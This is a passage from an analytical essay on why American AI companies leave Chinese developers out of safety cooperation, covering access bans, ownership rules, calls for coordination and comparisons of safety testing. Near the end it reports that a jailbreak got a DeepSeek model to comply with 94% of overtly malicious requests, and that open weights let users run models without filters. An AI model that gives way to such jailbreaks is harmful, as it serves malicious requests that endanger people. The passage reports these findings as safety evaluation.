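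The companies that signed the Seoul commitments made parallel promises, and none has to show another its models or methods. The commitments also did little to make joint work easier. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, the only Chinese company that had signed, on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, so American companies need a licence to send it controlled technology. An American developer would therefore have needed legal advice before sharing a safety technique with Zhipu.

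### Who may use the models

The most visible exclusions are from access to the models themselves. Companies need access to test each other's models for dangers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, although selling access is not itself safety cooperation.

In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in China that it would soon block their use of its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) also lists North Korea, Iran and Russia as unsupported. OpenAI gave no specific reason, and GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* notes that China had itself long blocked ChatGPT. OpenAI's competitors Alibaba and Zhipu quickly invited the affected developers to switch to their models, according to ITPro Today's *OpenAI Taking Steps to Block China’s Access to Its AI Tools*.

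Form of government does not explain which countries are on OpenAI's list. OpenAI supports access from Afghanistan, which the Taliban rule, and from Azerbaijan and Bahrain, which are not democracies. Belarus, a close ally of Russia, is not on the list. Hostility with the United States predicts these cases better than dictatorship does, though not perfectly, since the Taliban are not American allies.

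In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) introduced a stricter rule. It bars companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places such as China. As worded, the rule would cover Volvo Cars, a Swedish carmaker majority-owned by the Chinese company Geely. An expert quoted by TRT World called it the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive acknowledged the rule would cost the company revenue.

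OpenAI and Google, by contrast, supplied their models to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both confirmed this to the Financial Times in July 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). The Pentagon has accused all three parent companies of links to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal because American export controls apply to particular entities and places, and Singapore is not restricted.

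World Journal's *OpenAI、Google賣AI模型給黑名單中企 美遏中政策爆漏洞*, a Chinese-language account of the same investigation, describes OpenAI's conditions most fully. OpenAI allows some Chinese-owned companies to use its models in countries where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for distillation. In June it suspended users linked to Alibaba, whom it suspected of copying, and told the US government. OpenAI also said that a company's origin was not the only factor in its decisions, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026).

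Anthropic banned companies that OpenAI and Google were willing to serve. The Chinese customers and the American law were the same for all three developers, so neither can explain the difference.

### The guest list

In September 2026, Amodei proposed in an essay that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards before their governments tried to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reported that Altman and Musk endorsed the essay. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also endorsed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" a few days later.

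China Daily replied on 14 September that the plan sounded like "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The editorial, quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, argued that Washington was moving its restrictions from chips to software because the chip controls had failed. Tom's Hardware quotes the newspaper as saying that the American companies wanted to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI.

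The complaint about the club is largely fair. A handful of American companies are drafting standards that they hope others will follow, and no Chinese company is known to be involved. China made a similar complaint about the 1963 test ban, which three nuclear powers wrote before inviting other countries to sign. But two of the three alleged aims, good policies and eager investors, are commercial, and an American company would want both even if China had no AI industry. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang likewise attributes Amodei's proposals to competition rather than to a dislike of China's political system. Neither newspaper is independent of the state, but in both explanations values are a pretext.

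The American executives also differ among themselves. Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. In a statement covered by The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he argued that no single country or laboratory should accumulate outsized power. Amodei, by contrast, wants the United States to widen its lead. Altman did say that companies most needed government help with international coordination, so he was not offering to negotiate with DeepSeek himself.

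China Daily soon took a more conciliatory tone. Its opinion piece *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), published the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, called the American companies' agreement a rare display of unity and argued that the real question was how to govern AI effectively.

### Whether law, copying or profit would be enough

Each exclusion could have causes unrelated to values. The table lists rough judgements of whether each cause would have been enough by itself to explain the exclusion.

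| Exclusion | Antitrust law | Export controls | Fear of copying | Commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Chinese members in the Frontier Model Forum | No | For some companies | Probably | Possibly |
| OpenAI's block on use from China | No | No | Possibly | Doubtful, as it loses customers |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | No | No | Only for some customers | Doubtful, as it loses customers |
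| Companies in democracies coordinate first | No | Partly | Partly | Possibly |

Antitrust law explains the least about why Chinese companies are left out. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. But that problem would arise even if only American companies took part, so inviting DeepSeek would not create it. Jointly excluding Chinese companies might even add to the legal risk, since competitors who agree to boycott another company can also break the law. OpenAI and Anthropic each set their access rules alone, so no agreement was involved. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work on shared safety.

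Export controls matter more for the newest models. By July 2026 the US government had begun to control some of them individually, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An American company that gave a Chinese partner special access to such a model for joint testing might well break the law, whatever it thought of the partner. Companies have much more legal freedom to share older models and general safety methods, as the sales in Singapore show.

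Fear of copying could explain a good deal, but developers can act on it without banning customers based on ownership. OpenAI tries to monitor its Chinese-owned customers and cut off those it suspects. That may not work well. Google admits that a skilled copier can easily avoid geographical limits, and Anthropic found its own ban hard to enforce and had to start closing loopholes in the summer of 2026. Anthropic could reasonably argue that it can't distinguish an honest Chinese-owned customer from a front for a competitor, though this argument is weaker for a carmaker than for a cloud company that trains its own models.

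A company might still have a commercial motive for a rule that loses sales, if the rule slows competitors or pleases officials in Washington. Anthropic did cite competition, warning that Chinese companies could use its models to compete globally with "trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. Its main argument, though, was that laws can compel companies controlled by authoritarian states to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees prefer. It also wanted AI to "advance democratic interests". The legal argument reflects distrust based on China's political system, and the wish to advance democratic interests is closer to distaste, so this exclusion is the best candidate for a real value objection.

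Anthropic's treatment of OpenAI supports this reading. OpenAI was a much greater commercial threat than any Chinese company, and Anthropic had accused it of breaking its terms, but Anthropic still let OpenAI keep access for safety testing. The announcement about Chinese-owned companies mentions no such exception. If profit were the only motive, Anthropic would probably have treated OpenAI at least as harshly.

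But two days before it announced the rule, Anthropic had named the sovereign wealth fund of Qatar, a monarchy without competitive national elections, among the investors in its latest funding round. An objection to authoritarian government therefore does not by itself predict whom Anthropic will deal with. The two decisions are not strictly inconsistent, because an investor with a small stake does not get the access to models that a customer does. Anthropic's May 2026 paper suggests another way to reconcile them, since it says the company is concerned about "any powerful authoritarian political systems" that have frontier AI. Qatar is authoritarian but not powerful in this sense. Anthropic seems to care about a country's form of government mainly when the country is also strong enough to be a rival.

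### American rivals who attack one another's values

Contempt for a rival's values does not necessarily prevent American AI companies from cooperating. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman of betraying the organisation's founding mission. In February 2026, after Anthropic mocked OpenAI in advertisements, Altman called Anthropic an "authoritarian company" and complained that it blocked companies it disliked from using its coding product. Seven months later, he and Musk both backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

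Endorsing an essay commits a company to very little, so this example is fairly weak evidence. The joint tests of 2025 are better evidence, since each company risked embarrassment. In November 2025, OpenAI urged frontier developers to share safety research and find ways to reduce race dynamics (Das 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). A year later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for common standards while defending commercial competition as a way to prevent a concentration of power. But none of the American companies has yet given another the power to stop its training runs. They have agreed on much more with each other than with Chinese developers, but mostly on things that leave them free to compete.

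American rivals can sue each other in the same courts, staff move between them and take knowledge of their practices along, and journalists report their quarrels in detail. In the two-player example, these advantages make each company more confident that the other will keep its word, or at least that it will find out quickly if the other does not, and they have little to do with whether the companies like each other. Altman's warning about a company that uses powerful AI "to impress their worldview onto everyone else" is similar to Amodei's fear about Beijing. Altman can work with a company he suspects of that ambition partly because American law applies to both of them. No court has reliable authority over both an American and a Chinese company, and the two governments treat each other as military rivals.

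### Whether Chinese developers take less care

A developer might also avoid cooperating with Chinese developers because it considers them careless. This would not be an objection to their values, although people often connect it with China's political system.

Fewer Chinese than American companies publish evidence of their safety work. According to Anthropic's May 2026 paper, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's more recent count was 5 of 10. The rise from 23% to 50% may overstate progress because the second list is shorter. If the three extra companies on the longer list had still published nothing, the new figure would be 5 of 13, or 38%. Both counts also cover only published results, and a company may test a model without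 publishing what it finds.

Tests of the models provide more direct evidence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, on a version of DeepSeek's R1. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The centre belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead of China, so independent confirmation would be useful, but an 86-point gap is too large to dismiss as presentation. Anthropic also cites an independent April 2026 assessment, which found that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models did.

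In a *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1 was about as safe as GPT-4o in the company's own tests, and safer with DeepSeek's filtering system switched on. These more favourable results do not necessarily conflict with the American ones, because a model can refuse plain requests and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. The filter protects only people who use DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download them and run the model without the filter.

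Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, which makes poor safeguards more dangerous and good ones easier to remove. They have a commercial reason to do so, since free and cheap models draw users away from better-known American ones. Meta has also released the weights of many of its models, so the practice is not limited to companies under one-party rule.
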